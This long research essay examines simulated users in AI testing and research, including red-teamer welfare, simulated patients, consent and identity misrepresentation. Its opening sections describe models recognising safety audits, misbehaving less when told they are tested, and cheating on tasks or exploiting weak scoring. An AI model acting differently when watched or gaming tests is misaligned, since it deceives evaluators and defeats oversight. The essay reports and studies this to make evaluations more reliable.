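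The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones, and all three companies have released stronger models since.

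One of the test sets came from Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher gives Petri a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user, and can also write the target model's instructions and make up its tool results. A judge model reads the conversation and scores the target for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

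Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues ran about 50 Petri audits on each of three models and had each model classify its own conversations. Petri's test set was the hardest to recognise as a test of the 13 they compared, but averaged over the questions, 62% of GPT-5.4's answers still indicated a test, as did 91% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 97% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Those percentages are limited evidence that the models can detect tests, because the models also mistake many real conversations for tests. In a separate experiment on real coding sessions, models gave "test" answers 41% of the time when Claude Opus had written the assistant's replies and 60% when Gemini models had. The AUROC is more informative because it measures only whether test conversations score higher than real ones.

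Asking a model whether it is being tested may also arouse suspicion. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. Other researchers avoid asking by training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such classifiers separated test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found a similar internal distinction and suggests that models may easily identify existing tests of deception as artificial. But this information can be present in a model without affecting its behaviour.

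### What models reveal during audits

The simplest measure of unprompted recognition is how often a model writes that it may be in a test. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this rate rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training, according to Anthropic figures cited by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of another model. It also reports that some training meant to improve the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 at least doubled its evaluation awareness. If a model misbehaves less in tests after such training, its behaviour may have improved, or it may just have become better at recognising tests.

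Developers have already lost some test results because models said they recognised the tests. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, one of which offered the model a chance to commit blackmail. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that the model had often said it recognised the tests, and that it no longer trusted them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

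Counting how often a model says it is being tested can underestimate how often it recognises a test, because it may recognise one without saying so. The count can also rise for reasons other than greater recognition. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more of these remarks from that model than from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently.

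Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives an example of silent recognition. In one of the company's roughly 4,100 audit sessions, which were based on about 2,100 scenarios, a simulated user became heavily dependent on the model over many simulated months. The model handled this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting friends, family and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text described the conversation as a graded, synthetic exercise. Much later, the model's written reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the conversation was role-play or a consistency test.

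As evidence that the model protects vulnerable people, this session is weaker than it looks, because the model might treat a real person differently. The session doesn't show that it would, though, and the translations may be inaccurate. In other transcripts, the tool indicated that the model believed it was being tested on whether it would refuse, but the model complied with the request anyway.

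For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported how often recognizing a test seemed to affect the model's decisions. An investigating model examined each audit transcript along with translations of the target's internal activity, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the translations linked the suspicion of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

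cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The 43% is also a judge's reading of each transcript. To measure an effect, researchers need to change how readily the target recognises a test and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Acting differently

The easiest way to make the target more likely to recognise a test is to tell it that it is in one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, and in some runs added a line at the start of the prompt telling them the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it.

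A model can therefore behave much better when it knows it is in a test, and the size of this effect can differ greatly between two successive versions. But peralice calls the results tentative. They come from a single task with no simulated user, and the added line may have worked partly as a warning to behave.

The post also reports that, across a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a known scoring flaw, and peralice's impression was that the two models exploit weak scoring about equally often. If so, a developer who relied on the tasks designed to tempt the models would have thought Fable 5.2 much more honest than Opus 5.5.

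Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite three groups, one at Anthropic, that directly strengthened or suppressed the internal model activity associated with recognising a test and found that safety-related behaviour changed. This is good evidence that recognition can change behaviour, though such interventions may also disturb other things in the model.

How much awareness of being tested matters in routine audits is less clear. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested much more often than earlier models did, but found only modest effects on its behaviour.

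### Making the simulation harder to spot

Developers have tried to make audits more realistic so that the target is less likely to recognise them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and returns implausible ones for rewriting. The developers also revised the scenarios by hand, adding specific names, places and background, removing statements that nobody was watching, and making the opportunities for bad behaviour appear later and less obviously.

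Some cues have to stay, because a test of whether a model will misuse unusual authority must give it that authority. The filter is meant to remove only avoidable cues, such as inconsistent tool results or a user who behaves oddly, and the developers acknowledge that the boundary isn't always clear.

The audits covered ten target models. For Claude models, the filter alone reduced stated evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the revised scenarios alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that had mentioned being tested in 40% of conversations would still do so in about 21% with both.

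Misbehaviour stayed at broadly similar rates for most of the models. Recognising tests may not have been suppressing much misbehaviour, or the models may have kept recognising tests without saying so. The revised scenarios were also less tempting, and several targets took drastic action on their own initiative less often, apparently because they missed or ignored the better-hidden opportunities. The weaker temptation could have offset an increase in misbehaviour caused by models recognising tests less often.

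Training a simulated user to write more like a person may do little to make whole conversations harder to distinguish from real ones. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes models built to write user messages resembling those in the public WildChat logs. Individual messages became harder to distinguish from real ones, but when Petri's auditor used these models in tests of flattery and excessive agreement, the complete conversations were as easy to distinguish as before. The paper presents evidence that the harmfulness of the scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations gave the audits away.

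In another study, Anthropic got a larger improvement by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases instead of having it invent them. A judge saw one audit and one real conversation and picked the one it thought was real. The realism win rate, which is how often the judge picked the audit, rose from an average of 4.6% to 32.8%; 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The rate at which targets cheated on their tasks did not change significantly.

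### Starting from real conversations

A developer with an existing product can use real users' messages instead of simulating a user. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having a new model write another. The researchers automatically removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed their data to be used to improve models.

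When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of those from traditional tests, such as coding benchmarks. Replay therefore removed nearly all of the difference that this model could detect when asked.

OpenAI also checked whether replays predict behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur, and made similar predictions for earlier models in hindsight. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 conversations, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For behaviours that became much more or less common after a release, replays predicted the change better than OpenAI's usual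 set of difficult prompts did.

The method needs no simulated user only because it stops each conversation after one new reply. It can't show how the person would have answered that reply, or whether a failure would have developed over the next ten messages. OpenAI reports that in early experiments, simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve its estimates. Replays also can't be expected to reveal behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still uses red-teaming for those.

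Agents are harder to replay because files and websites change. OpenAI replayed 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used coding agents based on GPT-5.4, this time with GPT-5.5 as the agent and another model simulating the tools. It gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it was at the time and a database of past tool responses. When a classifier compared replayed sessions with real ones, these resources raised the rate at which it mistook the replay for the real one from 11.6% to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

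Old conversations can also contain clues that the system is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages of real conversations, but how test-like the conversations seemed still depended partly on which model had written the original replies. Anthropic starts only a few of its audits from real sessions, partly because one model's transcripts are unfamiliar to the next model and partly to avoid tailoring an audit too closely to one situation.

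Outside testers rarely have a company's logs, so OpenAI tried the same method with 100,000 WildChat conversations. Estimates of how common a behaviour is were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent company data. Public conversations are therefore a usable but less accurate substitute.

### Human testers on artificial tasks

A target may recognise a test even when hired people take part. A recruited customer may type like a real one, but the shop, the order and the errand are still invented. In the study by Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, the other 12 test sets were even easier to recognise than Petri's conversations, although people had written much of their material. One spreadsheet task included a warning that someone would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as decisive evidence of a test, but GPT-5.4 considered the task a practical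 business one.

The study can't be used to compare human and simulated testers, because most of the test sets are fixed prompts rather than live conversations, and it doesn't treat human attackers as a separate group. It counts 20 of Anthropic's red-team prompts as real use and ten prompts from a public hacking competition as tests.

No published study seems to have directly compared how often models recognise tests with simulated users and tests with real people. In the τ-bench experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people and language models played customers with the same errands and dealt with the same agent. Researchers could show those conversations to a target model and ask which were tests. If it recognised both the human and the simulated conversations equally often, the artificial errand would be the main giveaway, and replacing the simulated customers with recruited people would not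 solve the problem.

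## Does simulation protect people from harm?

The moral case for simulation is that testing AI systems can hurt people, that a language model playing a person can't be hurt in the same way, and that researchers can learn enough from it to leave people out. Simulation does keep some people out of dangerous tests, but some of the risk moves to those who review the worst results, supply the conversations that simulators learn from, or use the finished product.

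### What red-teaming does to red-teamers

A red-teamer testing whether a chatbot will write racist propaganda may have to think like someone who wants it. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed harmful content for a living, and interviewed 22. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors use language, then brought the findings to the team to work through together. Some workers described intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and moral injury (distress from acting against one's own moral beliefs). Skilled red-teamers could be affected more, because they cause more of the harmful output.

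The problems reported in the survey were milder than those in the interviews. Average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week on harmful content slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked on it for longer stretches (0.43), but these correlations don't establish cause. Only nine of the 67 did any red-teaming. The study covered people still doing such work, so it would have missed anyone who had quit because of it.

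Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that red-teaming carries a risk that content moderation mostly doesn't, because red-teamers help produce the material. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. Participants still showed physical signs of stress, and there was some stress even when the learner communicated only by text. Knowing that the other party is a machine may therefore not fully protect red-teamers, although stress during an experiment is not the same as lasting harm.

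Pendse and colleagues also report nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder among red-teamers, but rely on Zhang and colleagues' study and on press accounts. They acknowledge that the crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's chatbots in 2022 felt positively about the work. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) report in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that Anthropic had consulted specialists to design safety measures for those workers.

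Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still describes that research as limited. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-authored all three of the works by Zhang, Pendse and Gillespie described above, so they are not fully independent. Much of the concern is based on the experience of content moderators, who have a longer record of psychological harm. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), which used clinical diagnostic interviews to study moderators' mental health, mentions red-teaming only as a possible extension of its findings.

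In January 2025, contract workers filed a class action against Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem, three companies involved in training AI models (Morgante, 2025, *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*). They allege that the companies failed to tell them how disturbing the material would be, and they claim injuries including depression, anxiety, PTSD and moral injury, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Tasked with Troubling Content*. These are allegations, and they concern AI training broadly, not just red-teaming. But *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) also reports that crowdworkers often do such tasks with little or no warning about graphic content.

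Employers can also overestimate how well they protect people. Gillespie and colleagues describe a red-teaming event with more than 2,000 volunteers at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference. Nobody used the on-call therapists, and the organisers took this as a sign that the event had been safe. But people may avoid a therapist because of stigma, or because they don't realise they need one. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, every worker had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it.

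### The people who check the results

An automated red-teamer can take over writing the attacks, which is the part of the job that Pendse and colleagues consider distinctive. Even a list of prepared prompts can help. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring not to have invented the prompts. But that person still had to read the answers, and automation can produce far more of them.

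Suppose ten people each read 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 5% are disturbing. Each person sees 50 disturbing replies, and the team sees 500. The company then switches to a program that generates 100,000 replies and a classifier that selects the worst 2,000 for human review, of which 80% are disturbing. If two people split these evenly, each sees 800 disturbing replies. Automation has spared eight people, but the other two see 16 times as much disturbing material, and total exposure has more than tripled.

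The company could avoid this by having people check only a sample. But automated judges make mistakes, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes a similar shift in crowd work, where automation takes over routine labelling and leaves people with more sensitive tasks, including adversarial testing. Gillespie and colleagues warn that automation may also make the remaining workers less visible and divert money from their support. Their essay offers no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens. A company that wants credit for protecting its red-teamers should be able to report how much harmful material those workers read before and after automation.

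### Patients who can't be hurt

The moral case for simulation is strongest when the failure being tested would injure the participant. Researchers can't ethically ask suicidal people to talk to an untested chatbot to find out whether it encourages suicide. A language model playing the patient can't die or develop PTSD, whether or not such models have welfare of their own.

Scripted conversations based on real cases of harm can reveal dangerous replies without putting anyone at risk. The simulated user doesn't have to be very realistic for this purpose, because a reply that encourages suicide is unacceptable whoever receives it.

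Other replies are harder to judge. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (2026) reports that mental health experts disagreed significantly about which chatbot advice was safe. Averaging their ratings was unreliable in high-risk situations, so a high average score from clinicians is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for someone in crisis. Even if clinicians find a simulated patient realistic, they can't observe how a real patient would have reacted to the same reply. Declaring a chatbot safe requires evidence about those reactions. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study would have given a developer false reassurance.

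Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* describes proposals to use simulated participants in research on suicide, to avoid the risk of provoking suicidal thoughts in real people. Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, called the idea "incredibly risky". If the simulated answers are wrong, they could lead to worse treatments and policies for the people the researchers wanted to protect.

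Simulated results are hardest to check in the studies where simulation would protect people most. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss a proposal to simulate riskier versions of studies such as the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners until the researchers stopped it after six days. Nobody could run the dangerous version with people to check the simulation. Researchers would have to rely on the simulation's accuracy in safer studies, which Hullman and colleagues point out does not guarantee its accuracy in riskier ones.

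A comparison with 156 published experiments found that language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects found in people. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. These two maximums may come from different models. If both applied to one model, it would produce a significant effect about as often when the human result was not significant as when it was. Finding that a chatbot harms simulated people would then be almost no evidence that it harms real ones.

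Simulated participants can give different results from people even on harmless tasks. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that GPT-4o failed to reproduce people's biases and added some of its own, which led to different findings from the human experiment. The researchers were able to discover this because they could safely recruit people for the same task.

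Many AI harms are mild enough to study in people. The experiments on manipulation and relationship-seeking chatbots exposed participants to some risk, but to nothing as dangerous as a chatbot encouraging suicide. Relying on simulation alone is therefore easiest to justify when the possible injury is severe, and harder to justify when researchers could recruit volunteers, limit the risk and stop the study early.

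### What research rules cover

American research ethics follows three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires a favourable balance of benefit and risk, and justice requires choosing participants fairly, so that the burden doesn't fall on whoever is easiest to recruit. Institutional review boards apply these principles under federal regulations called the Common Rule.

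The Common Rule defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" conducting research either obtains and uses information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with that person, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information or identifiable biological samples. A simulated participant is not a living individual, so a study that uses only simulated participants and no identifiable private information usually has no human subjects for a review board to protect.

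Part of a simulation study may still need ethics review if it involves interacting with living people. Park and colleagues, for example, interviewed people to build their simulations, although a model made the later predictions. The Common Rule applies mainly to research that the federal government conducts or funds, so many companies' product tests would fall outside it even with human participants. Replacing those participants with simulations therefore doesn't necessarily remove a safeguard they would have had.

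It makes sense not to require consent from a simulated person, but the greatest danger of a simulated study is that a wrong answer will harm people who had no part in it. Extending the existing ethics review to simulations wouldn't address this danger. Under the Common Rule, review boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the results among the risks of the research, even for human studies.

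Other safeguards are still undeveloped. In Scientific American, the AI ethicist Eleanor Drage called for guardrails on how researchers create and use simulated data, and said there seemed to be none. In 2026, Hullman and colleagues still found limited guidance on when simulations can support valid conclusions about people. A useful rule would require researchers to state which conclusions are based only on simulated people and who could be hurt if those conclusions are wrong.

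One worker interviewed by Zhang and colleagues wanted red teams to include people from many backgrounds, but noted that repeatedly reading offensive material about one's own group can do lasting harm. Simulating these people could spare them from having to read it. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that affected communities are already often left out of red-teaming or included only as a token. A poor simulation could therefore give them even less say and leave them with a less thoroughly tested product.

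### Moving the risk to the public

If a simulated test misses a harmful failure, the product's users may encounter it without having agreed to a test and without supervision. Whether a human trial would have protected people overall depends on how many participants it would expose to harm and how likely it would be to catch the failure.

Suppose a product really is harmful, and harms a share h of those who use it. A trial with n people harms n × h of them on average. Without the trial, N members of the public would use the product before the company noticed and fixed the problem. If the trial lowers the chance of a harmful release by d, it prevents d × N × h injuries on average. It therefore prevents more injuries than it causes when

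d > n / N

If a product would reach a million people before anyone noticed the failure, a trial of 1,000 people has to lower the chance of a harmful release by only 0.1 percentage points to spare as many people as it exposes. If the company would notice after 10,000 users, the trial has to lower that chance by 10 points, which may be too much to expect for a rare harm. If the product injures one user in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 1,000 people contains even one injury is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%.

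By this calculation, skipping human trials is most dangerous for widely used products whose failures take a long time to notice, such as a chatbot that gradually makes people dependent. The calculation treats an injury as equally bad in a trial and after release. This understates the case for a trial, because trial staff can watch for early signs of harm, stop the study and offer help.

But whether a trial is ethical depends on more than the total number of people harmed. No review board would approve a trial that it expected to cause a suicide, no matter how many later users it might protect. Consent doesn't solve this, since someone in crisis may be unable to weigh the risk freely. For the most severe harms, developers may have to rely on simulation and careful monitoring after release, and accept that they will learn less than they would from a trial.

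Lawsuits suggest what can go wrong after a chatbot is released. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes lawsuits that blame chatbot makers for encouraging suicides and for driving some users to psychosis or murder. Early in 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technology over harmful and manipulative conversations with minors. These allegations don't establish what tests the companies had run or whether a trial with people would have found the problem. If they are true, though, the people harmed were ordinary customers, some of them children.

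### Consent to being imitated

The most realistic simulated users learn from real people's conversations. A simulated patient in a suicidal crisis would probably be more realistic if its developers had records of real people in that state. Those people would not have to take part in the experiment, but developers would be using some of their most private conversations, perhaps without their knowledge.

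The Common Rule's definition of a human subject offers limited protection to people whose conversations are used to build simulations. Researchers who receive conversations they can't link to anyone are generally not studying human subjects and don't need consent under that rule. Removing names reduces the risk of exposure but may not eliminate it, because people in crisis describe relatives, workplaces and events that others could recognise. A model trained on the conversations can also repeat private text. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) notes that language models can retain long passages word for word.

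Even willing contributors may not have agreed to everything researchers do with their words. WildChat gave people free access to a chatbot in return for permission to collect their conversations. Zhu and colleagues later used such conversations to build profiles of individual users. Someone might be happy to share a conversation with researchers but object to being simulated as a customer in repeated tests. For its replays, OpenAI required a general permission to use data for improving models. That is better than giving people no choice, but it doesn't tell them that a program may one day imitate them.

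A better consent process would name simulation as a purpose, explain who could use the simulator and let people withdraw their conversations before training. Withdrawing them afterwards is much harder, because a model doesn't store each person's contribution separately. Developers would have good reason to ask specifically for permission to use records of mental illness or abuse, even where the law doesn't require it.

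### The $2,125 experiment

Simulation can also protect people by saving money and time. A developer who can afford to test every update may catch a dangerous change before release, and a small charity that can't afford to pay hundreds of participants could still test its crisis chatbot.

Nautilus illustrates the possible savings with an unnamed study that cost $2,125 using simulated participants and would have cost an estimated $375,000 using people. The figures come from *Theorizing with Large Language Models* (Tranchero, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues, 2024) and have nothing to do with AI safety. The researchers paid $2,125 for GPT-4 to play 3,800 rounds of a game in which groups, usually of five players, search mountains for gems. They calculated that they would have had to pay human players $375,000.

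The $375,000 total for human players leaves out 500 rounds that the simulated total includes, because the researchers multiplied the prizes in those rounds by a million. Without those rounds, the simulated cost falls to $1,875, so simulation was 200 times cheaper for the rounds in both totals. But the comparison counts only GPT-4 credits and players' earnings. It leaves out the researchers' time and the cost of an earlier experiment with 350 people, which they needed to check whether the simulated players behaved realistically.

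In that check, groups of people still found the best gem in about 45% of rounds when the game revealed the location of the second-best one, whereas simulated groups almost never did. Some people had kept searching because they were bored, and others had chosen at random. Tranchero and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation to explore ideas that researchers then test with people. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) makes the same recommendation, although the saving was smaller. Its simulated auctions cost under $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar human study.

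The money saved by simulating people protects users only if developers spend it on safety. At 50 cents for a simulated round and $100 for a human one, a developer could test 200 versions of a product in simulation for the price of testing one with people, then put the most promising through a human trial. But the developer could also skip the trial and keep the money, leaving users to bear the risk of whatever the simulation missed.

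## What is lost when people are no longer asked?

People who take part in a study can object to a question, refuse to discuss something, or tell a journalist how the researchers treated them. Even if a simulated participant could predict all of a person's answers correctly, that person would still lose the chance to do these things.

Some objections to simulation are about evidence. The simulated answers may be wrong, or may not support the conclusion that researchers draw from them. More accurate models can resolve these objections, but they can't resolve the objection that people may have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, even if someone else can predict what they would say. Most citizens would object to cancelling an election, for example, even if a model could predict every vote.

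Some people who build simulations agree. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) presents a way to predict people's answers but opposes replacing participants with simulated answers, even accurate ones.

### Representation, inclusion and understanding

Agnew and colleagues make the fullest argument from participation. Of the sixteen substitution proposals they reviewed, eight promised more diverse data and six promised to protect participants from harm, besides the benefits of speed and cost. They take these aims seriously, but also list practical obstacles, such as models that output false information, reflect attitudes from the time of their training, and reproduce minority views poorly. They concede that better models may overcome all of these obstacles, so their main argument rests on three values.

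Representing people means bringing their needs and views into a decision and responding when those views change. A model trained on a community's old writing reflects some of that community's views, but the community has no way to correct the model's mistakes.

Inclusion means sharing power, an idea that comes from Sherry Arnstein, who argued in a 1969 essay on public planning that real participation redistributes power to people who lack it. Even a paid data labeller can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical project to a regulator. When a developer replaces that person with a model, some of these powers pass to the developer and others disappear. A company that simulates a marginalised group to make its data more diverse may therefore collect more data about the group while involving fewer of its members.

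Understanding a participant depends on what philosophers call intersubjectivity, the researcher's assumption that they would see the situation much as the participant does if they were in the participant's place. Suppose a person compares two website designs and clicks "2" on a seven-point scale. The researcher reads this as a preference because the researcher knows what having a preference is like. If an alien nudged the mouse and registered a "2", the researcher would have no reason to read it that way. Agnew and colleagues think language models are less foreign than the alien, since they learn from human writing, but still too foreign for a researcher to imagine being in their place.

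The alien example is weaker than the argument about inclusion because it concerns a limit on what the evidence can show, which a long record of accurate predictions would reduce. If a model's ratings had matched people's in hundreds of earlier design studies, a researcher could reasonably treat its next rating as a forecast without assuming that the model has preferences. The researcher would have less reason to trust the model's explanation of *why* people prefer a design.

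Making simulated participants more accurate doesn't make research more inclusive, because they can't use a real person's power to refuse or complain. Agnew and colleagues accept that some communities may want to give up their role in research, but say that developers would first have to ask those communities.

### Interviewing a model

In *Simulacrum of Stories* (2024), Kapania, Agnew and colleagues had 19 experienced qualitative researchers interview a simulated participant. Qualitative research studies people's experiences in depth, often through long conversations. Each researcher brought the transcript of a real interview from a recent project, on a subject such as gig work or technology for older adults. They gave GPT-4-turbo a description of a similar participant, interviewed the model for 30 to 45 minutes, and compared its answers with the transcript.

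At first, many of the researchers were surprised by how familiar the model's answers sounded. One had studied older adults, and the model's answers repeated their complaint that care home residents had little control over their routines. But after several questions, the researchers began to notice differences.

One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps told drivers very little, but some drivers corrected her, saying they got all the information they needed. The model simulating drivers rarely challenged a question's premise unless she prompted it to. Another researcher had interviewed occupational therapists, who at first described the recommended practice of not separating people with dementia from other residents. They admitted only on the fourth day that they often had to separate them, while the model simulating therapists gave only the recommended answer.

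A third researcher described a low-income Latina student who had just won a place at an elite university, and the model focused on what her community lacked. When the researcher removed the demographic details, the model described a student with plenty of resources and a supportive family.

Kapania and colleagues group the researchers' concerns into six limitations. The simulated answers lacked the concrete detail of lived experience, and it was unclear whose viewpoint they expressed. The method gave researchers too much control over what they would hear, took away participants' consent and agency, and erased communities' own perspectives. It also risked making qualitative research look like something a program could do faster.

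Consent includes the right to say nothing. In one researcher's study with human participants, a gig worker clearly knew more about a sensitive practice than he wanted to discuss. A model simulating such a worker might describe the practice in full, using posts that other workers had written for one another.

Kapania and colleagues call this kind of substitution the "surrogate effect", a term from the scholars Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora. A model's answers replace those of a community that has not agreed to this, and they hide the work of the people whose writing and labelling made the model possible. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a possible consequence, in which officials treat a simulated community's acceptance of a policy as the real community's consent.

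The study is better evidence about researchers' objections than about what models can do. The researchers knew they were talking to a model, and most were sceptical beforehand, which may have affected what they noticed. They used a single model, with fairly simple descriptions of the participant. Hoda Heidari, who co-wrote the study, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies?* that people contribute nuances that models cannot, "no matter how good the technology is". An experiment with one model from 2024 can't establish that. A stronger test would give researchers human and simulated transcripts without telling them which were which. William Agnew worked on both this study and the review of sixteen proposals, so the two are not independent.

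The objection about consent applies however good the answers are, but developers can partly meet it. Park and colleagues asked interviewees for permission to use their interviews in simulations, warned them that private details might leak, and promised that for 25 years they would remove anyone's data on request. The simulations may still represent group members who never agreed, but so does any survey that uses a sample. Survey respondents, however, answer each question themselves, while Park and colleagues' participants agreed to let a model answer questions they might never see.

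### Portraits by outsiders

A model that stands in for a group may also misrepresent it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests whether models answer like a group's members or like outsiders imitating them. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. In the summer of 2023, the researchers told four models, including GPT-4, to answer from the perspective of each identity. For each identity, they collected 100 answers from members, 100 from outsiders and 100 from each model.

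The researchers compared the answers using six measures of similarity, based on wording, meaning or a five-point rating. They applied these to four models, giving 24 comparisons per identity on what it is like to have that identity in America. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons when playing a White person, 18 when playing a person with impaired vision and 16 when playing a non-binary person. On two political questions, with 48 comparisons per identity, they were significantly closer in 15 for a White person, 27 for a person with impaired vision and 32 for a non-binary person.

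These counts somewhat exaggerate the evidence, because the researchers applied all six measures to the same answers. The effect also depended on the task, and did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive or reworded one more positively.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson think the cause is that people rarely state their identity when they write online, so text that mentions a blind person is often written about blind people by someone who can see. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

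The models also made groups look more uniform than they are, giving less varied answers than people did on almost every measure. A hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five possible ratings. The researchers attribute this to training models to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer, and they expect newer models trained the same way to have the same problem.

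That explanation is doubtful. Suppose 70% of a group would answer A and 30% would answer B. If a model gives A a probability of q, its average training loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.7. Perfect training of this kind would therefore teach the model to answer B 30% of the time, not to drop it. The lack of variety may come from imperfect learning or from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, which all four models had received in some form. If so, developers could reduce it by training models differently.

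The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Names instead of labels.** Telling a model to be "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, though not with every model. It helped less for White men and women, and a name can't indicate a disability.
- **More randomness.** Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied as people's in meaning.
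- **Personas without demographics.** When the aim was only to collect many different ideas, short invented biographies usually worked better than race, gender or age. Even star signs worked well with one model.

Later studies suggest that the problem outlasted the 2023 models. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) found that five models asked to invent people from personality questionnaires produced too many who were young, educated, white and Western. When the researchers raised the score for psychoticism, a trait linked to hostility and impulsiveness, several models produced too many non-binary and LGBTQ+ people. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) reports that current models invent some age and gender differences and understate others.

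Richer information about individuals seems to reduce differences in simulation accuracy between demographic groups. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that using full interviews reduced the largest of these differences in Park and colleagues' study.

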